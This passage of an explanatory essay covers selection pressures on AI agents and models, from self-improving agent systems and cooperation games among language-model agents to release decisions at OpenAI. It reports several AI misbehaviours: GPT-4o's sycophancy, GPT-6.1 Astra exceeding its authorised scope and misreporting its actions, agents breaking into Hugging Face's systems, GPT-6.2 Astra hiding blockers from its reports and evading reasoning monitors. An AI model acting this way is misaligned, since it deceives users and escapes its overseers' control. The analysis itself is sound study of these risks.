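The Huxley-Gödel Machine improved the choice of parents. Two newer systems change how a parent produces a child. These changes are meant to raise the transmission term of the Price equation.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps its predecessor's method of choosing parents but gives the editing agent more evidence. Earlier systems based each change on one failed attempt. The new system can also compare the same agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. Suppose one failed task depends on components 1 to 5 of an agent's scaffold, and another on components 4 to 8. If a single faulty component caused both failures, it must be 4 or 5, so a random guess has a one in two chance of finding it, compared with one in five from one failure alone.

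When the system compares two agents from different lineages, the failing agent reads the record of the other's attempt and writes its own version of the better method. A trait can therefore pass from one lineage to another, even though the system does not splice code. Harris's model of self-designing programs does not allow this transfer between lineages.

Liu and colleagues ran both machines with the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each run used 200 tests and produced 24 new agents. On eight H100 graphics processors, the Mendel Gödel Machine took 96 hours for SWE-bench Verified and 40 for Polyglot, and the other machine took about as long. The first two rows of the table show scores on the tasks used for selection. The last two show how the agents bred on Polyglot performed on other benchmarks without further changes.

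| Benchmark | First agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified subset | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro subset | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual subset | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's large gain on Polyglot did not carry over to the other two benchmarks, so most of it was probably specific to Polyglot. Its SWE-bench agent did better when Liu and colleagues replaced the language model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scoring 70.0 per cent compared with 45.0 for the first agent. The Mendel Gödel Machine's agent scored 75.0. These outside tests are useful, but like the earlier re-run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, they come from researchers presenting a competing method.

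The reduced versions of the Mendel Gödel Machine show how uncertain single runs are. It scored 79.7 per cent on the Polyglot subset without comparisons between tasks, and 74.6 per cent without comparisons between lineages. The second score is lower than the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9 per cent, although that system makes neither kind of comparison. Either comparing tasks alone lowered the score, or scores vary by several points from run to run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs, and warn that the language models may have seen public benchmark material in training.

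Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, address a different limit of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its agents get better at modifying themselves as they get better at the test, because both involve programming. If the test were writing poetry, a better poet would not necessarily be better at rewriting its own code. The agents also can't alter the procedure that proposes changes. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both the agent that performs the task and the agent that modifies it, and its descendants can rewrite both parts.

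The resulting system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot. It also improved at reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for robots, and agents bred on those two tasks were good at producing agents that grade mathematics. When the researchers transferred the modifying part and the task-performing part separately, the modifying part accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Its new features included a persistent memory and a way to track the performance of earlier agents. A child can thus inherit better methods both for doing the task and for producing its own children. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, because the language models, the tests and the distribution of tasks stayed fixed.

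In the main experiments, people also fixed the rule for selecting parents, which favours agents with high scores and few working children, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In preliminary experiments, the system could modify that rule too. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes a related system, Dream-RSI, that improves only its policy for exploring and leaves the coding agent unchanged. It tests new policies by replaying records of earlier searches. Both systems remain breeder scenarios, because people still choose the tests. But once a search can rewrite its own selection rule, the people running it no longer directly decide which agents multiply.

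## Selection among agents that interact

When agents trade, negotiate or play games, their scores depend on which other agents they face, so selection that changes the mix of agents also changes the scores in the next round.

### Frequency dependence and the replicator equation

The replicator equation describes frequency-dependent selection among agents that leave copies in proportion to their payoffs:

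xᵢ(new) = xᵢ · fᵢ/f̄

Here xᵢ is the share of type i in the population, fᵢ is its average payoff and f̄ is the population's average payoff. Types that do better than average grow and types that do worse shrink. The continuous-time version is dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄). The ratio fᵢ/f̄ is the relative fitness in the Price equation, but fᵢ now depends on all the shares.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect:

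| Own choice | Payoff if the other cooperates | Payoff if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

An agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose 90 per cent of agents always cooperate, the rest always defect, and they meet at random. A cooperator earns 3 against another cooperator and 0 against a defector, so it averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. A defector earns 5 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector, so it averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The population's average is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89. If agents are copied in proportion to their payoffs, the cooperators' share falls to 0.9 × 2.7/2.89, or about 84 per cent, in the next generation. It drops below half after four generations and below 1 per cent after eight, when the average payoff is close to 1.

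Mean fitness can fall here, unlike in the simple version of Fisher's theorem, because a copy inherits its parent's strategy but not its payoff. In the first generation, the selection term for payoff is +0.112, because agents with higher payoffs are copied more. The transmission term is −0.187, because both types now meet more defectors, so the average payoff falls by 0.075.

The result changes if agents mostly meet their own type. Suppose 70 per cent of each agent's meetings are reserved for its own type and the rest are random. Cooperators then earn 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2.7 = 2.91 and defectors earn 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4.6 = 2.08, so the cooperators' share rises from 90 to about 93 per cent. With these payoffs, cooperators gain at any share if more than half of meetings are reserved in this way, and lose at any share if fewer than a third are. Between those two limits, they gain when rare and lose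 when common. If 40 per cent of meetings are reserved, for example, cooperators settle at a third of the population.

Repeated meetings can also protect cooperation. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat agents earn 30 points each. Against an agent that always defects, tit-for-tat earns 9 and the defector 14, while two defectors earn 10 each. Tit-for-tat spreads if it starts above one-seventeenth of the population (about 6 per cent) and dies out if it starts below that, so of two populations under the same rules, one can end up cooperating and the other defecting.

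*CoopEval* (2026) applied replicator dynamics to a mixed population of language models playing such games. Qwen-30B ranked second best when all the models were equally common, but second worst after selection had changed the mix. A developer who had tested it only in the even mix would have expected it to do well.

### Rank, spite and group performance

Some selection rules depend only on an agent's position relative to its rivals. Suppose two agents have 10 points each, and one gives up 1 point to reduce the other's score by 3. Both lose points, finishing with 9 and 7, but a developer who copies the higher scorer in each pair will copy the agent that did the damage, behaviour that biologists call spite.

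Spite is less advantageous in larger groups, because it harms one rival while the agent falls behind all the others. If an agent gives up c units of fitness to reduce the fitness of one of its n − 1 rivals by h, the average rival loses h/(n − 1). The agent gains on the average rival only if h/(n − 1) is greater than c. If c is 1 and h is 3, the agent gains on the average rival in a group of two or three, stays level in a group of four and falls behind in any larger group.

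Developers can instead select on absolute scores or on the performance of whole groups. The table compares the three rules in two cases. In the first, the spiteful pair competes with a peaceful pair whose members keep their 10 points. In the second, a defector and a cooperator (5 and 0 points) compete with two cooperators (3 points each).

| What the developer copies | Spite | Prisoner's dilemma |
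|---|---|---|
| The leader within a pair | Favours the spiteful agent | Favours the defector |
| The highest absolute score | Favours the peaceful agents | Favours the defector |
| The pair with the highest total | Favours the peaceful agents | Favours the cooperators |

Selecting agents by absolute score removes the reward for harming a rival, but not the reward for exploiting a partner. Selecting by group total removes both rewards in these examples, although copying an entire successful group also copies any free riders in it.

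Hammond and colleagues warn that selecting AI systems on their performance relative to one another could favour aggression, dishonesty and spite. They list as an open question whether agents rewarded this way are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded on absolute performance. Relative measures, such as leaderboards and Elo ratings, are common in AI development.

### Self-play and leagues

In chess or Go, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Developers use this in self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. The copies improve along with the agent, so it always has an opponent at its own level. Gradient descent usually updates each agent, and the training program selects which versions to keep as opponents. Hammond and colleagues consider self-play critical to the success of superhuman systems such as AlphaGo.

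Opponents that improve together can also develop abilities that nobody planned. In a 2019 experiment at OpenAI, simulated agents played hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned points when the seekers couldn't see them, the seekers earned points when they could, and neither side earned anything for using objects. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers then learned to climb in with ramps. After the hiders began to lock the ramps in place, the seekers learned to ride boxes over the walls by exploiting a quirk of the simulated physics. The hiders responded by locking the boxes too. Climbing walls with ramps had no use until the hiders built walls, so no fixed test written at the start would have rewarded it.

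Hammond and colleagues describe an agent that learned to manipulate other agents, whose interests partly conflicted with its own, through a shared communication channel. They worry that deployed agents could likewise push one another to develop new abilities without a developer overseeing the process.

Self-play doesn't always lead to progress. If an agent trains only against its latest version in rock-paper-scissors, it may learn to play paper against rock, then scissors against paper, then rock against scissors. Each version beats the one before it, but after three steps the agent is back where it began. Its win rate against an exact copy of itself can't reveal this cycle, because that rate is about 50 per cent however good the agent is.

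League training reduces the problem by keeping old versions as opponents. DeepMind used it for AlphaStar, which reached the highest human league in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar's main agents trained against the whole league and played more games against the opponents that tended to beat them. Suppose a program weights each opponent by (1 − p)², where p is the agent's chance of beating it. An opponent the agent beats 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.01, and one it beats half the time has a weight of 0.25. If these are the only two opponents, the program picks the harder one in 96 per cent of games.

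The league also contained "exploiters", some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. An exploiter may lose to most other opponents, so a developer who kept only the agents with the best overall records would discard it. The main agents would then keep the weakness it had found.

### The donor-game experiment

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied selection among language-model agents that could help one another by giving up some of their own resources. Each of 12 agents started with 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents were paired at random, and one member of each pair, the donor, chose how much to give up; the other, the recipient, received twice that amount. Agents switched roles from round to round. No two agents met twice, so a recipient could never repay its donor, and cooperation had to depend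 on reputation. The donor saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most resources survived and the other six were discarded. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and final scores, then wrote modified strategies of their own. The process ran for ten generations. Every agent in a run used the same model, and each of the three models had five runs with different random seeds. Vallinder and Hughes ran the game twice per generation, with the final roles reversed the second time, and averaged the results so that agents wouldn't survive merely because they were recipients in the last round.

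Average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose only weakly with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell slightly from a low level with GPT-4o. A randomly chosen Claude strategy from the first generation opened with a donation of 40 per cent, and one from the tenth opened with 62 per cent. The corresponding GPT-4o strategies opened with 20 and 6 per cent. All three models have since been superseded.

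Claude's success also depended on the starting point. Cooperation took hold in only three of its five runs. First-generation agents donated an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent in those three runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest a threshold of initial cooperation, like the one for tit-for-tat, but five runs are too few to establish whether it exists or where it lies.

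In another version, donors could punish a recipient by spending x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's. With this option, average resources rose somewhat with Claude, changed little with GPT-4o and fell sharply with Gemini. Gemini punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o in 1.65 per cent and Claude in 0.06 per cent. Claude punished so rarely that the punishments themselves can hardly explain its gain. The possibility of punishment may have made its agents more generous, or the difference may be due to chance, since Claude's runs varied widely.

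Survival in this game depended on rank, and punishment, like spite, means accepting a loss in order to harm another agent. Punishing usually lowers an agent's chance of survival, because giving up x to destroy 2x reduces the average payoff of its 11 rivals by only 0.18x. The exception is an agent just below the cut-off that punishes the one just above it.

The donations could have risen because generous agents survived more often than mean ones, or because Claude wrote strategies more generous than those it read. These two explanations correspond to the two terms of the Price equation. In the best Claude run, selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out such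 a bias in how strategies changed. They propose testing new agents against a fixed population.

### Newer models in pairs and large groups

No one seems to have published a rerun of this experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, though researchers have taken up some of its questions. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), for example, studies whether public gossip can sustain cooperation in a similar game between self-interested agents.

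Most of the evidence on newer models comes from other games. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Populations of 12 agents then went through a Moran process, in which copies of more successful agents replace less successful ones until only one attitude is left. If success made no difference, each attitude would win a third of the time from an equal start. With the default prompt, aggressive agents took over in 2 per cent of 500 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, and in 14 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

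When Zúñiga Bolívar gave each move a 10 per cent chance of flipping to its opposite, aggressive agents won more often for every combination of model and prompt. An accidental defection can set off a series of retaliations between agents that would otherwise cooperate. With the same chance of error and two thirds of the agents starting out aggressive, aggressive agents won 52 to 77 per cent of the time, close to the 67 per cent expected by chance.

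OpenAI's models cooperated more here than GPT-4o did in the donor game, more likely because the game is different than because the models have changed. Partners in this game meet 1,000 times, so they can reward and punish each other directly. GPT-4o also did well in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), the source of the method. Its cooperative strategies won 53 per cent of runs under the same conditions, the same share as those of GPT-5.4 Mini.

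Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found much worse outcomes in large groups. They simulated 512 users, each with an assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini and an instruction to be either collective or selfish. The models had written the strategies in advance. After each generation, every user compared its payoff πᵢ with the payoff πⱼ of a randomly chosen other user, and copied that user's model and instruction with probability:

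p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

The intensity of selection, β, determines how strongly a difference in payoff affects what gets copied. If β is 0, users copy with a probability of 50 per cent regardless of payoff. If the other user's payoff is higher by 0.2, the probability is 55 per cent with β = 1 and 98 per cent with β = 20. Willis and colleagues used β = 1 and payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, so the largest possible difference gave a probability of only 73 per cent.

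Users played one of three games in groups of 4 or 64. In the public goods game, each agent keeps one unit or contributes it to a pot, which is doubled and divided equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half contribute. In the shared resource game, agents that take too much reduce what is left for later rounds. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is measured on a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent).

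| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that selection between groups helped cooperation in small groups. If half of all users are collective, one in sixteen random groups of four contains only collective users, and its members may all earn high payoffs and attract imitators. A random group of 64 almost never does. But group size also changes the incentive to contribute. An agent gets back half of what it puts into the public pot in a group of 4, and about 3% in a group of 64. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

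Hendrycks predicts that selection will favour selfish AI systems, and the results for large groups fit this prediction better than those for small groups. Even GPT-5.4 Mini, the most cooperative model in Zúñiga Bolívar's pairs, supplied the selfish strategies that came to dominate two of the three games in groups of 64. Willis and colleagues obtained these results by assuming that users care only about payoffs, which leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. They also found that the exact outcomes depended on β, although larger groups remained riskier at other values.

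### What experiments with heredity can show

Many simulations put agents under pressure but don't let them leave copies. In GovSim, language-model agents share a resource, such as a stock of fish, that collapses if they take too much. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated this work and extended it to newer models, mixed groups and instructions in Japanese. Such a simulation can show whether an agent restrains itself or takes what it can to survive, but not whether that behaviour would spread, because no later agent inherits it.

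Agents can inherit behaviour without a program that copies whole agents. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), simulated agents that share a resource pass on behaviour by imitating one another and by agreeing on group norms. When the researchers removed both imitation and norm formation, the simulated societies collapsed rapidly in every environment tested.

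Experiments also differ in how much can change between generations. In the studies by Zúñiga Bolívar and by Willis and colleagues, a copy inherits an attitude and draws its strategies from a fixed collection. These designs can show which existing attitude wins, but not what strategies might develop next. In the donor game, new agents rewrite what they inherit, so changes can accumulate. The donor game agents also knew the rules and were told that the best half would survive, which makes it hard to distinguish the effect of selection from deliberate planning.

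Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ruled out planning in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, had no memory, and were told nothing about payments or bankruptcy. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, with a prompt rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. In a neutral version, the experimenters randomly chose both the two agents to remove each round and the parents of their replacements. Each version had ten runs.

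| Version | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Selection may not account for the entire rise in accuracy from 37 to 94 per cent, because accuracy also rose to 67 per cent in the neutral version, where success had no effect on copying. That increase was not statistically significant, but it may mean that the model tends to make prompts more thorough when it rewrites them. Selection did contribute, since final accuracy was significantly higher in the market with fines than in the neutral version. The rise in tokens in that market was not clearly different from the neutral result, and Pilgrim and colleagues don't attribute it to selection.

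In the market that charged for tokens, selection worked against any such tendency. Although wrong answers cost nothing, accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes. The agents' ancestry also indicates strong selection. In eight of the ten runs in this market, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral version.

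In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, prompts that kept agents solvent became more common, even though no agent was trying to survive. A simulation that only measures how hard agents try to survive would miss this kind of change. But the agents never interacted, so the experiment can't show how a strategy's success depends on how common it is. The donor game can show this, but it lacks a neutral version, in which survivors are chosen at random. Running one would show how much of Claude's growing generosity came from selection.

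## How systems are chosen for release, use and reuse

In the experiments with interacting agents, a single rule determined which agents were copied. A commercial model is selected by a series of parties, each with a different fitness criterion.

### From candidate to retirement

The table follows a model that runs on its developer's own servers.

| Step | Who chooses | Main criterion | What multiplies |
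|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of candidate | Engineers | Scores on internal tests | The weights that go forward to further testing |
| Safety review | Safety staff and managers | Whether the model meets a required standard | Nothing, if the model fails |
| Limited trial | The company, which also picks the testers | Problems and benefits that the testers find | Running copies for a small group |
| A/B test | The company, using data on its users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Running copies for a sample of users |
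| Release | Managers | All of the above, plus cost and timing | Running copies for every customer |
| Routing | A program or the user | How difficult the request is and what an answer costs | Running copies of the model that gets more requests |
| Withdrawal | The company | Usage, cost and harm | Nothing, although a successor may keep some traits |

Developers can choose among checkpoints, which are sets of weights saved at different points in a training run, or among models trained with different data or settings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Engineers often tested many small changes to the training separately, combined them in one model and evaluated the result. They were therefore selecting changes before they selected a model, and changes that work well separately may do harm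 together.

OpenAI then tested the combined model with fixed sets of questions, informal conversations with experienced staff (which it calls "vibe checks") and safety tests. The safety tests could block a release but mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured invented answers and deception, mainly to track its overall progress.

A blocking test, or screen, removes variants with an unwanted trait before anyone copies or releases them. Unlike a low score that counts towards a total, failing a screen can't be offset by high scores on other traits. Suppose a company rates two candidates from 0 to 100 for persistence on difficult tasks and for staying within the user's instructions. The first gets 70 and 90, the second 95 and 75. If the company adds the ratings, the second candidate wins by 170 to 160. If it first rejects any candidate that scores below 80 for staying within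 instructions, the first wins.

High capability can also delay a release. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI was the first leading company to slow a release for such a reason. Astra came out in September, but OpenAI planned to give the model's most advanced cybersecurity features only to a group of testers at first.

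An A/B test gives one group of users the new version and another group the old one, then compares how they respond. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Suppose each version has 100,000 users who each rate one answer, and 61 per cent approve of the new version compared with 60 per cent for the old. The standard error of the difference is:

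√(0.61 × 0.39/100,000 + 0.60 × 0.40/100,000) ≈ 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points

The one-point gap is more than four times as large, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck. A large sample makes it more certain that users approved more often, but it doesn't show whether the answers were good for them.

After release, a company can still change how much each model is used. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it introduced a router, a program that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons for longer. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the router considered the type and difficulty of the conversation and learned from users' preferences, measured correctness and occasions when users switched models themselves. Such a router could raise the slower model's share of requests from 10 to 40 per cent without changing either model or creating a new variant.

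### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update went wrong even though it had passed almost all of these steps. Its training used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and the training procedure makes highly rated responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes intended to improve how the model used memory and recent information.

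The new model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes it as single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model exploits quirks in the people judging its answers instead of improving the answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI did not publish a comparison that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

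OpenAI's internal tests of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the expert testers didn't name it as a problem with this version. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

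OpenAI went with the favourable numbers despite these vague doubts. The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed, because both the test and the training relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. Suppose 2 per cent of conversations involve a user who wants approval for a bad plan, and the update raises the thumbs-up rate in those conversations from 40 to 90 per cent. The overall rate rises by 0.02 × 50 = 1 percentage point. That is the whole gap in the A/B example, so what looked like a clear improvement might have come entirely from the model approving bad plans.

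The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and ended the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April. A company can replace a variant this quickly for so many users only because it runs all the copies.

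In the same announcement, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The update contradicted the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that he was concerned that the company had trained and deployed a model with goals so different from the ones it wanted.

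OpenAI then changed its fitness criterion. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give its testers' impressions more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. These changes would probably have stopped the April update, since a sycophancy test could have confirmed what the testers only sensed, but a model could still pass with a fault that nobody has named or noticed.

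### Users bring GPT-4o back

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users protested. Some had organised their work around the older model or preferred its writing, while others described losing a companion. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that the company would watch usage when deciding how long to offer older models.

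GPT-4o survived because its users were attached to it, although its developer considered the successor more capable. OpenAI had blamed the April failure on short-term feedback, which suggests measuring satisfaction over months instead of minutes. But many who defended GPT-4o in August had used it for months, so a long-term measure of loyalty would have favoured it too. Neither measure distinguishes users who return because the model helps them from those who have become dependent on it. The protests also came from people who cared enough to complain, so they don't show what most users wanted.

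In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That figure counted people with free accounts, who could not select GPT-4o, so the share among users who could select it must have been higher. Even 0.1 per cent of hundreds of millions of users is several hundred thousand people.

OpenAI also said that users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth had influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led it to offer more control over ChatGPT's personality. If so, some of GPT-4o's traits remained in ChatGPT after the model itself was removed, because users had asked OpenAI to reproduce them. Counting the copies of a model still running would not measure this form of inheritance.

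### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The April 2025 decision put users' approval ahead of testers' doubts. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to introduce in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or gave a false account of its actions.

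GPT-6.1 Astra improved on earlier models in at least one way, which was that it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. An agent that keeps trying after it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but it may try something the user never allowed. A developer who selected only for finished tasks could therefore favour both persistence and going beyond scope. OpenAI's decision resembles the earlier example with two candidates, where a minimum standard for following instructions ruled out the more persistent one.

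OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing models without outside safety checks. During the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without these pressures, the same test results might not have stopped a release. Jain's statement gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether the company had raised its standard.

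The result of a screen also depends on who designs it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within scope. But the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out cyberattacks in simulations much more often than Sol, as AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. According to TNW, Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. Both findings can be true because a model can improve across many ordinary tasks and become worse in one kind of cyber test. A company's view of which model was safer would therefore differ depending on which of these sets of tests it used.

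### GPT-6.2 Astra and the new review process

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

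GPT-6.2 Astra passed, but its test results were mixed. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. However, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work, a fault the system card covers in a section called "Blocker Deception".

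OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for two faults, one of which was poor reporting of its own work. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much better at this than GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra, not with the shelved model. The comparison does show that the screen allowed a release to be less honest than the last, as long as the fault stayed within some limit.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both changes add to METR's concern that models may look well behaved because they have learned to evade detection.

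Capability and cost also favoured the new model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer tokens. Bloomberg reports that, according to OpenAI, the model beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

GPT-6.1 Astra has no public copies, but later models may descend from it. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra came from that base. If it did, the screen removed one variant but not the model underneath, and later training had to remove that model's faults.

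### How public leaderboards select

Buyers, journalists and investors use leaderboards to decide which models deserve attention, and developers use them to decide which variant to release. The best known is Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. LMArena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model.

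In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised a rating of 1417 for a version called Llama 4 Maverick Experimental, which put it second on the LMArena leaderboard. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and did not offer it for download, so people attracted by the score copied a different version. When the downloadable version was added to the leaderboard, it ranked around 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it changed its policies to reinforce fair and reproducible evaluation.

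Later that month, Singh and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an analysis of about two million Arena contests and 243 models. They found that a few companies could test many variants privately, publish the score of the best and withdraw the rest. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

Testing many variants and publishing the best one's score raises that score in two ways. The first is luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. If the 27 variants had been equally good and each rating had a standard error of 8 points, the highest would have been about 16 points too high. Singh and colleagues showed the role of luck by entering identical copies of a model under different names. The copies received different scores, and other models ranked between them. The second effect doesn't depend on luck. If the variants differ in how much voters like them, testing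 27 finds a more likeable one than testing two.

Fresh votes after release would remove the first effect but not the second. Whether the second is unfair depends on what the leaderboard is for. If it is meant to find the model that voters prefer, a company that searches harder for one deserves its rank. If people read the ranking as a measure of general quality, private testing favors companies that can afford to search for what Arena voters like.

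Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 models with published weights shared 29.7 per cent, an average of about 0.36 per cent each. Companies can use such data to learn what visitors ask and which answers they like. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. ArenaHard's questions resemble those in the Arena, so the gain does not show that the model became better at other work.

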